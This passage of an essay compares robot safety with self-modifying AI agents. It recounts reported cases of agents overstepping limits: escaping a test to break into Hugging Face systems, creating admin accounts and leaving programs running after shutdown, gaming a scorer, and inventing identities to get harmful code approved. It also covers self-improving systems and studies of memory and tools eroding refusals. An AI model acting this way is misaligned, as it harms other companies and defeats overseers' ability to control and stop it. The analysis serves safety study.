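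Giving a robot a new ability takes a lot of human work, even when the robot learns, whereas the coding agent wrote its date converter in the middle of another job. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the usual procedure, in which people guide a robot through an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times and then train a neural network to imitate them. Three hundred demonstrations of 20 seconds each come to 100 minutes of recording for one skill, not counting the time to set up the equipment and train the network. Holson estimates the resulting precision at 1 to 3 cm, which is enough for folding towels, a task the robot can also do without a sense of touch.

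Slow teaching inconveniences robot makers but helps safety engineers. When a skill takes days to teach, there is a record of who taught it and time for a new risk assessment before anyone uses it.

### Agents that reached other people's computers

People who think self-modification matters more can reply that a system needs only a network connection to act on the world. In 2026 they could point to several cases.

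The largest incident was in July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that agents got out of the test environment, reached the public internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues count about 700 participants. Of 533 agents that had already been using the message board for some hours, over 90% joined quickly. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. They ran commands on 41 parts of Hugging Face's dataset service, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to some of its infrastructure. OpenAI says that they went from running code in one place to this wider control in under 13 hours.

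Two models took part. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the work. Both models ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, because the company wanted to measure their full ability to attack software.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes two other incidents. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it to exchange messages about their tasks and made some of their edits under a name that looked like an administrator's. In the other, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to persuade a real maintainer to approve the code. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them to run harmful programs.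 Fortune (2026) reports that the agents in the institute's tests used Anthropic's Mythos model.

The British case is the most relevant to the argument about bodies. An agent without a body can get a person to do physical tasks for it. Computers also control pumps, vehicles and robots, so an agent with enough access might use a machine that belongs to someone else.

So far, though, the known harm has been to data, accounts and working time. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* described the damage disclosed by then as limited, and Hugging Face had found no sign that anyone had altered the models it offers to the public. Unlike a stolen password, which a company can replace, a crushed hand may never recover. The incidents show that software can reach other people's property without a body, but not that software alone is as dangerous as a heavy machine is to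 the person standing next to it.

The evidence also has limits. OpenAI has an interest in how people see the episode. Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but the company could remove non-public information from their report. They also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Still, the two reports agree on the main events, and Hugging Face's own records support the connection between them.

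### How long it took to stop them

A worker can stop the arm with one movement. OpenAI needed weeks, although it owned the computers, the models and the test.

OpenAI had a warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported unusual activity. Staff traced it to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages through a shared internal service, and decided they did not need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use made the service fail, OpenAI took it offline and repaired it. The company resumed this type of test on 7 July, and agents began the new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as an account of signs the company missed or did not act on.

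The attack slowed on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July without knowing whose agents they were. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and had reported it to the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the following day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

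OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, about activity inside the company. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, its staff realised that its agents had probably carried it out, and they blocked the test entirely. By 23 July they reported that they had shut down every job that used the research model or its relatives, but on 29 July they found one more version still running and shut that down too.

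Most of the delay came before anyone tried to stop the agents. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it blocked the test within a day. The delay didn't depend on any agent resisting being switched off, and in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, agents that planned to alter their own records were trying to fool the scorer, not people. Nobody had connected the harm at one company with the program running at another, whereas when a robot arm hits someone, everybody in the room knows which machine to turn off.

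The on-call staff on 27 June had to decide whether the alert was serious enough, so OpenAI in effect had an emergency stop, which depends on a person, but no automatic protective stop. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American he was surprised that OpenAI had only recently begun monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step separately. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company already had something close to a protective stop for agents and had left it off for the test.

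Stopping the agents also did not undo or end everything they had started, whereas a robot arm that has stopped leaves no part of itself working elsewhere. Some agents had set up small programs to send information back to the message board after the agents had finished. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model came across access keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator rights. During the clean-up, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 message stores and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

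The assumption about place and stopping therefore fails only partly for networked agents. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could switch them off there, and it did. Nobody could do that with a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The agents' effects, however, were spread across OpenAI, Hugging Face, a customer's rented computer at a third company and an account at a fourth.

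### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Several experts think it is misleading to say that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue", as many headlines did. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the system was asked to do something and did it by cheating. Fortune quotes a similar comment about a case involving Anthropic's agents, that they "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

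That goes too far for the July case. OpenAI had told the agents to attack particular practice targets, not another company. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word "rogue" for behaviour far outside what the developers intended, but not if it means that a model developed malicious goals of its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

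Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, agrees that the agents were still trying to get a high score on the test they had been given. He finds this reassurance misleading, because the system in the classic thought experiment about dangerous AI also keeps the goal people gave it and pursues it in ways they never wanted. In the terms used earlier, an agent can be fully autonomous in carrying out a task someone else chose.

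Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says that talk of rogue machines lets the company avoid responsibility for neglecting basic engineering that could have prevented the incident. Considerable evidence supports her. OpenAI had seen agents misuse the same service in May and June, and it kept the test on a network with a route to the outside. Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI security at Meta, also thought the company should have cut the test off from the network completely, though he did not know the details of the set-up.

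Khlaaf is less convincing when she denies that the models have autonomy. She may mean that they have no intentions of their own, but that is a separate question, and the agents were plainly autonomous in the engineering sense. Her main point does not depend on that denial, and it supports the engineering view more than the body-centred one. Physical isolation, an automatic stop and a named person in charge would probably have prevented the attack, and all three come from ordinary machine safety.

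### Robots and agents that are becoming more alike

The body-centred view works best if robots and software agents remain distinct. Developers are now combining them in several ways, and the question in each case is whether the machine extends its own abilities or only has a wider range that someone else has fixed.

Robots driven by general models mostly belong to the second group. Their neural networks turn camera images, and often a spoken or written instruction, into movements. The humanoid makers Figure and Tesla plan to train their networks on large amounts of video of people doing everyday tasks. Brooks doubts that video is enough, but even if it is, the company still collects the data, trains the network and installs it. A robot that can fold shirts, load a dishwasher and carry boxes does more than a welding arm, but it is still a fixed machine if its network stays the same while it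 works. Safety engineers would find it harder to list everything it might do, but they could at least test the version that people will use.

Li and colleagues arrange embodied systems in layers, from devices that only sense to robots that converse, plan and handle objects. The last layer, which they present as still to come, is "agentic" robots that also have lasting memory, use tools and modify themselves. Each layer inherits the earlier layers' ways of failing and adds new ones. For example, a false entry in an agentic robot's memory could make it repeat the same unsafe movement for months.

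Robots that revise models of their own bodies are much older. In 2006, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built a four-legged robot that started without a model of how its parts fitted together. It generated several candidate models, made the movement for which their predictions differed most, and kept the models that had predicted the result best. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot repeated the process and found a new way to walk. The robot literally modified itself, but it did so using a learning rule that its designers had written, and it mainly recovered an ability it had lost.

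In 2025 Philippe Wyder and colleagues demonstrated robots that grow by taking in parts. The robots consist of bars that lengthen, shorten and join at the ends with magnets. One pyramid-shaped robot added a bar, used it like a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster. Because its body had changed, a safety assessment based on its old size and speed would no longer apply. The robot has extended its own abilities only if its own program makes the decision to attach the bar. If a researcher directs it, the robot is a machine that people can rebuild quickly. A robot that does extend itself is limited by the supply of matching bars, while a software agent has no comparable shortage of parts.

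Agents that program robots may matter sooner. In Project Fetch, a 2025 experiment, the AI company Anthropic asked two teams of employees without robotics experience to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Anthropic's model Claude. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. The groups were tiny and people were in charge throughout, so the experiment shows little more than that a model can help beginners program a robot. The robot dog did not extend its own abilities. But if a general agent wrote and kept such programs without being asked, it would have taught itself to use the robot as another tool.

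Suppose the factory lets the coding agent write the task program for the box-stacking arm, and the agent doubles the speed to finish sooner. The arm's separate speed limit stops the arm just as if a human programmer had made the change, as long as the agent cannot alter the limit. The agent cannot get into an older safety controller with hard-wired connections, but a controller that accepts new settings over the factory network is much more like the systems that the agents got into in July.

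## Whether agents extend their own abilities without limit

A coding agent that taught itself to program the box-stacking arm would gain a new ability. If agents could keep gaining abilities indefinitely, engineers could never finish listing what an agent can do. But if the gains level off, a self-modifying agent is more like the X-15's controller, which changed within limits that engineers could test.

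Researchers have built agents that save new skills, agents that rewrite their own scaffold, agents that also rewrite the procedure for rewriting it, and models that update their own weights. Systems of each type have improved at their tasks, but their builders always kept some parts fixed, and those parts affect how far the improvement can go.

### Saving new skills

Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, adds new skills by saving them as code, without changing its language model's weights. The model proposes a task suited to what the character already has, such as making a wooden pickaxe, and writes a short program to do it. If the program works, Voyager saves it so that later programs can build on it. For example, a program for mining iron can call the one for making a pickaxe.

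*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that agents of this kind do not rewrite the process that improves them. Voyager's designers wrote the steps for proposing tasks, checking results and storing skills, and Voyager follows those steps every time. Minecraft also limits what Voyager can learn. The coding agent that saved its date converter changed itself in the same way, but a networked computer offers far more to learn than Minecraft does.

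### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that edits its own scaffold. They named it partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help, but their system tests each rewrite instead of requiring a proof.

It starts with one simple coding agent, a Python program around a language model with frozen weights. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one, and repeats five steps:

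1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test attempts and proposes a feature that might help.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

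A child agent does not have to outperform its parent to join the archive, because a feature that doesn't help now may become useful once a later agent adds something else. Weaker agents can also be picked as parents. The table shows a simplified version of the selection rule with made-up numbers, in which an agent's chance of being picked is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children.

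| Agent | Score | Children | Score ÷ (1 + children) | Chance of being the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 20% | 4 | 0.04 | 9% |
| The best so far | 40% | 3 | 0.10 | 23% |
| A newcomer | 30% | 0 | 0.30 | 68% |

The newest agent is the most likely parent, although it isn't the best agent, and the original agent could still start a new branch. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a successor system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges a possible parent by how well its whole line of descendants performs.

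Zhang and colleagues ran their system for 80 rounds, producing one new agent per round. On SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long texts and a step to review their own solutions.

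The researchers also ran two restricted versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so improved agents could not improve others. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest agent. The full system did better than both. The first comparison matters more for self-improvement because it suggests that the later agents were better at making agents as well as at the benchmark.

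Zhang and colleagues think many language models were probably trained on SWE-bench tasks. This makes the 50% score hard to interpret as a measure of general skill. It affects the increase less, because the first and last agents used the same model.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself because editing an agent is a coding task, like the benchmark tasks. *Hyperagents* contrasts this with poetry, where an agent that learned to write better poems would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. The earlier Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a fixed, human-written procedure for turning test results into an instruction about what to improve.

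In a hyperagent, a task agent does the job and a meta agent makes the changes. The meta agent can edit both the task agent and the procedure for making changes. It has access to the code, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left.

The researchers started with a very simple task agent that called the language model once and returned the answer. The meta agents then gave themselves a lasting memory and began tracking how well each version performed. On Polyglot, the gains were comparable to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had designed the system specifically for coding. The system also got better at predicting whether scientific papers would be accepted and at writing the scoring rules that simulated robots learn from. These gains held up on separate test tasks.

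The researchers then took hyperagents that had improved on paper review and robotics and had them build agents to grade answers to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The hyperagents were still good at improving agents in the new field, and nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the transferred task agent. This is the best evidence among these systems that an agent can learn something general about how to improve, beyond tricks that suit one benchmark.

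### Comparing failures

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps the overall search much the same but gives the agent better evidence before each edit. In earlier systems of this family, an agent usually studied one failed attempt. Here it can also compare its attempts at several tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another branch. It tries to work out what the other agent did differently and adapts that to its own program, rather than copying the other agent's code.

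Comparison helps because it narrows the search for the fault. Suppose a task needs eight parts of the scaffold to work and one of them is faulty. If the agent has only the failed attempt, the fault could be in any of the eight. If the same fault made it fail a second task, and the two tasks have only three parts in common, the fault must be in one of those three. If the agent picks one of the possible parts at random, and repairs the faulty part 60% of the time once it has picked it, its chance of success rises from 0.6 × 1/8 = 7.5% to 0.6 × 1/3 = 20%.

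This method raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model's weights. That is higher than the score Liu and colleagues list for GPT-5, which is much larger by the estimate they use. But this compares scaffolds as well as models, since GPT-5's score did not come from a scaffold evolved in this way.

When the researchers moved the evolved scaffold to another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that model solved 96.9% of the tasks. The scaffold therefore did not depend on the model it had evolved with, although the new model would probably have solved many of the tasks with a simpler scaffold. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that features from the Darwin Gödel Machine carried over to other models, benchmarks and tasks.

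### Changing the weights

In SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model reads new material, writes its own training examples from it and updates its weights by training on them. *Hyperagents* lists SEAL among systems that update their weights using data they generated or gathered by interaction. The model learns to write more useful examples, but SEAL's designers chose the training method and the tests that determine whether an example is useful.

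Changes to a model's weights are harder to check than changes to its scaffold. People can read a new script, even if it takes time, but they can't read a change to billions of numbers in the same way. Training on new material can also weaken abilities the model already had, so people would need to retest much more than the new skill.

In principle, an agent that edits its own code could also edit the program that trains its model. Zhang and colleagues expect such agents but did not build one, because training a large model would have taken a lot of computing power and made the experiment much more complicated. None of the systems described here both trains a new model for itself and freely rewrites the procedure it uses to improve.

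### What stayed fixed

| System | What it changes | Model | Tasks | Scoring | Choice of parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Its library of skills | Fixed | Chosen by the agent within one game | A fixed procedure for checking success | No parents; one agent continues |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | Fixed | Fixed benchmarks | Fixed | Fixed rule |
| Hyperagents | Its scaffold and improvement procedure | Fixed | Fixed benchmarks | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
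| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | Fixed | Fixed benchmarks | Fixed | Fixed rule |
| SEAL | Its weights | Changes | Chosen by researchers | Fixed | No archive of parents |

The fixed model probably limits these agents less than it seems to. Qwen's score nearly doubled with the model's weights unchanged, so the starting scaffold used only part of what the model could do. A better scaffold can make a model check its work, split up a long job or try again after a failure. But if the model can't solve a problem however the scaffold presents it, the agent needs a new model or an outside tool that can.

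The fixed tasks and scoring are a stricter limit. Once an agent solves every task, its score can't rise, and it can no longer be used to measure whether the next change helps. One answer is to let the agent choose harder tasks and revise the scoring as it improves. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, raises this possibility in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). He says each new AI might refine the definition of "better", so later generations could be quite different from the first. He adds that this also shows how hard it is to start the process.

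Scoring poses a difficulty for the claim of unlimited improvement. With a fixed score, measured progress eventually stops. If the agent can change how it is scored, its score can keep rising without the agent getting better at anything people care about. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to look for ways to fool a scorer, but an agent with permission to edit its own scorer would find this much easier.

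Of the parts kept fixed, researchers have come closest to letting the system change the rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* includes preliminary experiments in which the system could change that rule as well. The main experiments kept it fixed to isolate the effects of the hyperagents' own changes.

### Whether these systems are open-ended

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls Hyperagents and the earlier Gödel Agent "fully open-ended systems" because they can edit the procedure that modifies them. But Hughes and colleagues define a system as open-ended if its products stay novel and learnable, regardless of what it can edit. They counted AlphaGo as open-ended although it did not change the learning algorithm people had designed for it.

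These agents write Python, which can express any program that a computer can run, so an agent could in principle turn itself into any other program. Supporters can point to this possibility, but it doesn't show which programs an agent will find in 80 rounds.

*Hyperagents* is more cautious than the description of its system as fully open-ended. It reports useful improvements that transfer between fields, but says its experiments "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The evidence fits the weaker idea of open-endedness up to some time horizon. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment covers a horizon of 80 rounds.

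### Whether the gains level off

A score can stop rising because the agent has stopped improving or because the benchmark has few unsolved tasks left. The Mendel Gödel Machine reached 93.3% on Polyglot, or 210 of its 225 tasks, so even a far better agent could solve only 15 more. If scores levelled off from there, that would be weak evidence that the agent had stopped improving.

A rising score can mislead as well. Liu and colleagues analyse their method with a simplified model in which a scaffold has L parts, d of them are faulty, and each task needs k parts to work. The agent solves a task with probability

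P = ((L − d)/L)ᵏ

With 100 parts and tasks that need eight of them, the results are:

| Faulty parts | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 20 | 17% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 0 | 100% |

An accelerating score is not by itself evidence that an agent is getting better at improving itself. Repairing the first ten faults adds about 26 percentage points, and repairing the last five adds about 34. If the agent repaired one fault a day, its score would rise faster and faster even though its skill at repairs stayed the same.

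The model also assumes an end point, a perfect scaffold with no faults left. Liu and colleagues prove that comparing attempts makes a successful repair more likely if the comparisons are sound. They then set the size of this advantage as an input to their simulations, in which the agent gets close to the perfect scaffold sooner. These results support a faster approach to that end point, but they can't show that agents improve without limit.

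### Agents that build the next model

Laboratories also use agents to help build new models, which is different from an agent changing itself. Suppose an AI company asks the coding agent to speed up its training program, and engineers then use the edited program to train a new model. The agent stays the same, and the company decides whether to train the new model, how to test it and who may use it. Under Gao and colleagues' conditions, this isn't self-evolution because the agent didn't start the learning on its own initiative.

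The main safety advantage is that the company is accountable for the change and can test the new model before releasing it. That advantage shrinks if agents take over the decisions as well as the work. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

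Anthropic, as quoted in the Harvard Gazette, defines recursive self-improvement strictly, as requiring a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". By that standard, recursive self-improvement has not begun. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

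Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal post by an OpenAI employee, warns against treating every use of AI in AI research as dangerous. It distinguishes weak from strong recursion. Weak recursion means only that a technology is an important input to making more of it, which has long been normal in AI. The author is concerned about the narrower danger of AI controlling the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight.

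Who makes the decisions in AI development may be a better measure of recursive self-improvement than how much of the code AI writes. The important questions are who chooses the research problem, who judges the results, who starts the training run and who allows the new model to work on its successor. A company where people wrote much of the code but approved whatever an AI system recommended would be closer to recursive self-improvement in practice than one where AI wrote all the code but people still made those four decisions.

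In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised Claude on this share, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* cites the 26% figure and also reports that AI wrote over 80% of code by May.

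These shares do not measure how much faster the research goes. Sarma and colleagues note that AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research they automate or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* It then let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR's findings, published in November, suggest a faster pace than the August report did.

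The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's index of benchmarks have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is that the pace has roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, or only about 1.24 times at the low end of METR's range.

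Some sceptics answered that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing faster than its models' abilities. That can be true without contradicting METR, because computing power that grows by the same factor every year can contribute a lot to progress each year without making progress accelerate.

Other doubts are more serious. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varies between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

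Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster and would reveal commercial secrets.

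In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported much larger gains, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole might be moving only twice as fast. If AI speeds up 55% of the work by a factor of 12 and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50 of the old time, so the pace doubles. If AI did that 55% instantly, the pace would still rise only to about 2.2 times the old one. Further acceleration would have to come from the remaining work, such as waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which ones to run.

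METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion. It also found that people were still in charge and used AI mainly as an assistant, though there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold is now in dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that Anthropic has crossed it. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in its document on the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told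 investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second the direction of the company's research.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still says that today's AI can't build its own successor without people, though he thinks it may be able to soon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to his proposals, reports that Anthropic now bars any new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require at least 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished training its last three internal models roughly one to two months apart, so under that rule a new model would often be excluded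 from most of the work on the next one.

### What would settle the question

The most convincing result for people who see self-modification as a difference in kind would be a much longer run on tasks that keep getting harder. If a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 8,000 rounds instead of 80, and later agents gained more per unit of computing power than earlier ones, that would be evidence of self-accelerating improvement. The original agent would have to do the same job for comparison, and people outside the system would have to set the tasks and keep the scores. A finite run could not prove that improvement has no limit, but this result would make a nearby limit unlikely.

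A plateau in the agent's abilities would support the view that the difference is one of degree if it appeared while hard tasks remained and the agent could edit its whole scaffold. The evidence would be stronger if the plateau recurred with several models. It would be most useful to safety engineers if they could predict it from the early rounds, because they could then plan for the agent's eventual abilities before it had them. If they could recognise it only afterwards, they would still have to guard against unforeseen abilities.

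The robots in *Hyperagents* were simulated, so people who think a body matters more would want to see the gains carry over to a physical machine. If an agent that had improved itself on a computer could get a real robot hand to pick a match from a box and light it, Brooks's argument about touch would be much weaker. If agents kept failing at such tasks while improving at everything else, that would support his argument, though a heavy robot could injure someone just as badly in either case.

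The next few internal models may answer the question for laboratories. If Anthropic's pace stays at about twice the old one through 2027 while AI takes over more of the research, the speed-up will look like a one-time gain from better tools. If the pace doubles again without faster growth in computing power or staff, the most likely explanation will be that AI is helping to build better AI. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if the company shows them more of the evidence than it did in November.

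## Whether safety tested before a change survives it

The Darwin Gödel Machine tested how well each new agent could code, but not whether it would still refuse to write a virus. An agent can become less safe while getting better at its job, so a company that tested an agent's safety before deploying it needs to know how much of the result still holds after the agent changes.

In September 2025 Shao and colleagues published a broad set of experiments on this question. They examined an agent's memory, workflow, tools and model separately, and in most cases gave the agent the same safety test before and after a change. They call a harmful outcome "misevolution". It needs no attacker, because the agent can develop the fault while improving itself.

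### Lessons from ordinary repair work

The memory experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on 50 repair tasks from SWE-bench for three rounds and stored the strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then gave the agent RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious software, and had another model, GPT-4o, judge the answers.

The agent refused 159 of the 160 requests (99.4%) without the stored strategies and 87 (54.4%) with them. The number of successful malicious programs rose from 1 to 33. In the other 40 cases with the strategies, the agent presumably wrote irrelevant or incomplete code. The model's weights were the same in both tests, and the strategies came from fixing bugs in ordinary Python projects.

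The comparison is flawed because only the second test's prompt included an instruction to learn from earlier successes and use them to complete the current task. Some of the fall may be due to that instruction and not to the memories.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, a separate team (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect with different agents. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful requests. On all three tests, every model carried out more of these requests than before it stored the experience. The increases ranged from about 2 to 14 percentage points, much smaller than the change in SE-Agent.

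Zhao and colleagues also checked whether any longer prompt would have the same effect. On one web test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful requests before it had stored any experience and 51% afterwards. When the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, the figure was 38%. The increase therefore came almost entirely from the content of the memories.

In the cases where an agent had changed from safe to unsafe, its stored experience mostly described how to complete tasks and contained no examples of declining one. A routine for lighting a stove, for example, becomes dangerous if someone asks the agent to start a fire. Giving the agent more of these examples at once made it less safe, although each was harmless on its own.

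An agent can also learn from its memory to please whoever rates it. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent saw three successful and three unsuccessful past interactions before answering a new request. Averaged over the seven models tested, 71.8% of the answers put past ratings ahead of the interests of the user or the company. None did without the memories. In one case, a medical agent whose memory favoured reassurance told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible model and GPT-5 the least. Because the researchers wrote the memories by hand, the experiment shows how strongly misleading memories can affect an agent, but not how often an agent would collect them in real work.

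### Three attempts instead of one

The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise a model's work. AFlow started with a workflow in which the model gave one answer, and spent 20 rounds improving it on coding problems. In the best-scoring version, the model made three separate attempts and a final step chose among them.

On RedCode-Gen, refusals fell from 58 out of 160 (36.3%) to 9 (5.6%), while the rate of successful malicious programs rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. An engineer reading the new workflow would have seen nothing alarming, because it made several attempts and picked the best, which is a common way to improve accuracy.

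A rough calculation shows how this could happen without the agent learning anything harmful. Suppose each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the final step prefers any program to a refusal. The agent then refuses only if all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the close match may be partly coincidence. But Shao and colleagues found that the final step favoured more detailed answers. In one example, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over a harmless imitation that only printed messages.

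A safety test of the model alone would have missed this, since the model was the same before and after. The change affected which of its answers reached the user.

### Tools that are safe in one job and unsafe in the next

To test tools, Shao and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as writing a tool to unpack an archive into a folder. The second was similar but contained a possible trap. For instance, the archive might include a file whose name would make the tool write outside the folder and overwrite something important.

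Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of trials were unsafe, with rates ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The paper's introduction gives the figure as "over 76%", which matches only the worst model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge in this experiment, which may have lowered its own rate.

In 34.5% of trials, the failure came from a flaw in the tool itself. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a check that the new task needed. Testing each tool once, when the agent saves it, could therefore catch only about half of these failures. In another example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, telephone numbers and similar details from customer records, and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

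Unlike the memory and workflow figures, these figures don't measure a loss of safety, because the main results include no agents that did the second task without a stored tool. Such agents might have made many of the same mistakes.

Agents did even worse with tools from the internet. The researchers created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn each sample into a tool. Of the six models tested, the one that refused most often refused 27 samples (7.28%), while GPT-4o refused one.

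### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

To study changes to the model itself, Shao and colleagues used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model writes its own coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. They trained two small models this way for 200 steps, testing each one every ten steps on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell gradually throughout the training, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Before self-training, a different agent, which operates a computer by looking at the screen, refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. Afterwards, it followed those instructions and clicked on the sites.

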